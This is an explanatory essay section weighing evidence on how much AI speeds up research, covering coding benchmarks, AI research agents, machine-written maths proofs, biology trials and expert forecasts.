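How much AI speeds up research depends largely on whether it can take over the parts that people still do. Claude is already very good at experiments with a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean real models can be trained 52 times faster, because the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement.

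In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI system used for R&D to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly strip the lower branches but be unable to reach higher ones. If AI has the same limit, impressive early results are a poor guide to later ones.

Choosing what to do next is harder for AI. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models, including Mythos Preview, what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence for acceleration, but the sample includes only moments when the researcher had made a mistake. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did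 better only about 20% of the time.

Results on whole projects are also mixed. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, and the computing power cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

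In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used stricter judges. They gave Claude agents research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, although a run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers ended much the same way.

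### Mathematics, enzymes and laboratory work

We might expect AI to go furthest in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

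Many of the manuscripts include a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended theorem, but that is much quicker than checking a long proof by hand. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even if all 722 results are correct, how far they advance mathematics depends on which ones other mathematicians find important.

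In biology, it can be hard to tell how much AI contributed to even a single discovery. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude started from those findings, it may have saved researchers only the last part of the work.

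Controlled studies of AI in laboratories are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. After eight weeks, about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group had completed the main tasks, which is no real difference. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, however. The trial tested beginners using models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about what experienced biologists could do with the latest ones.

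In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a former student. The paper claimed that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool, and for a few months it seemed to provide much stronger evidence that AI was speeding up research.

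So far AI has achieved most in the fields that need the fewest physical experiments, as we would expect if waiting for experiments limits the pace of research. But mathematics and programming also have quick, automatic ways to check an answer, and it's unclear how much each advantage has contributed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up such easily checked work first and messier fields later. Avoiding physical experiments doesn't guarantee a large speedup either, since software releases rose by only 30%.

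### What do forecasters expect?

Most forecasts of the next few years are cautious. In a small METR study from August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software improvements, would triple in speed by 2029. The median AI expert said 20%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast in May 2026, when he put a 60% chance on an AI system being able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

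Business leaders expect much smaller effects. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Like Acemoglu's estimate, their forecast concerns AI that firms can use in the near future, whereas the century-in-a-decade claim assumes AI that can replace researchers.

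The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely it is that global technological progress will become dramatically faster as a result, "e.g. by a factor of ten". In 2016 the median answer was a 20% chance within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty years. The answers were the same in 2022.

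Most of these researchers therefore thought a tenfold speed-up was likely eventually, but not immediately, which would allow time for delays in experiments, factories and adoption. Their answers deserve only moderate weight, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on drug trials or copper mines, and fewer than a fifth of those contacted in 2022 replied. Answers to surveys like this also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 round, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task but 2116 for machines that could do every job, although the two questions are nearly the same.

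When such machines will arrive is a separate uncertainty. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Based on recent test results, the institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But earlier arrival wouldn't by itself make the later speed-up larger, because the two-year and thirty-year periods in the AI Impacts question begin only once the machines exist.
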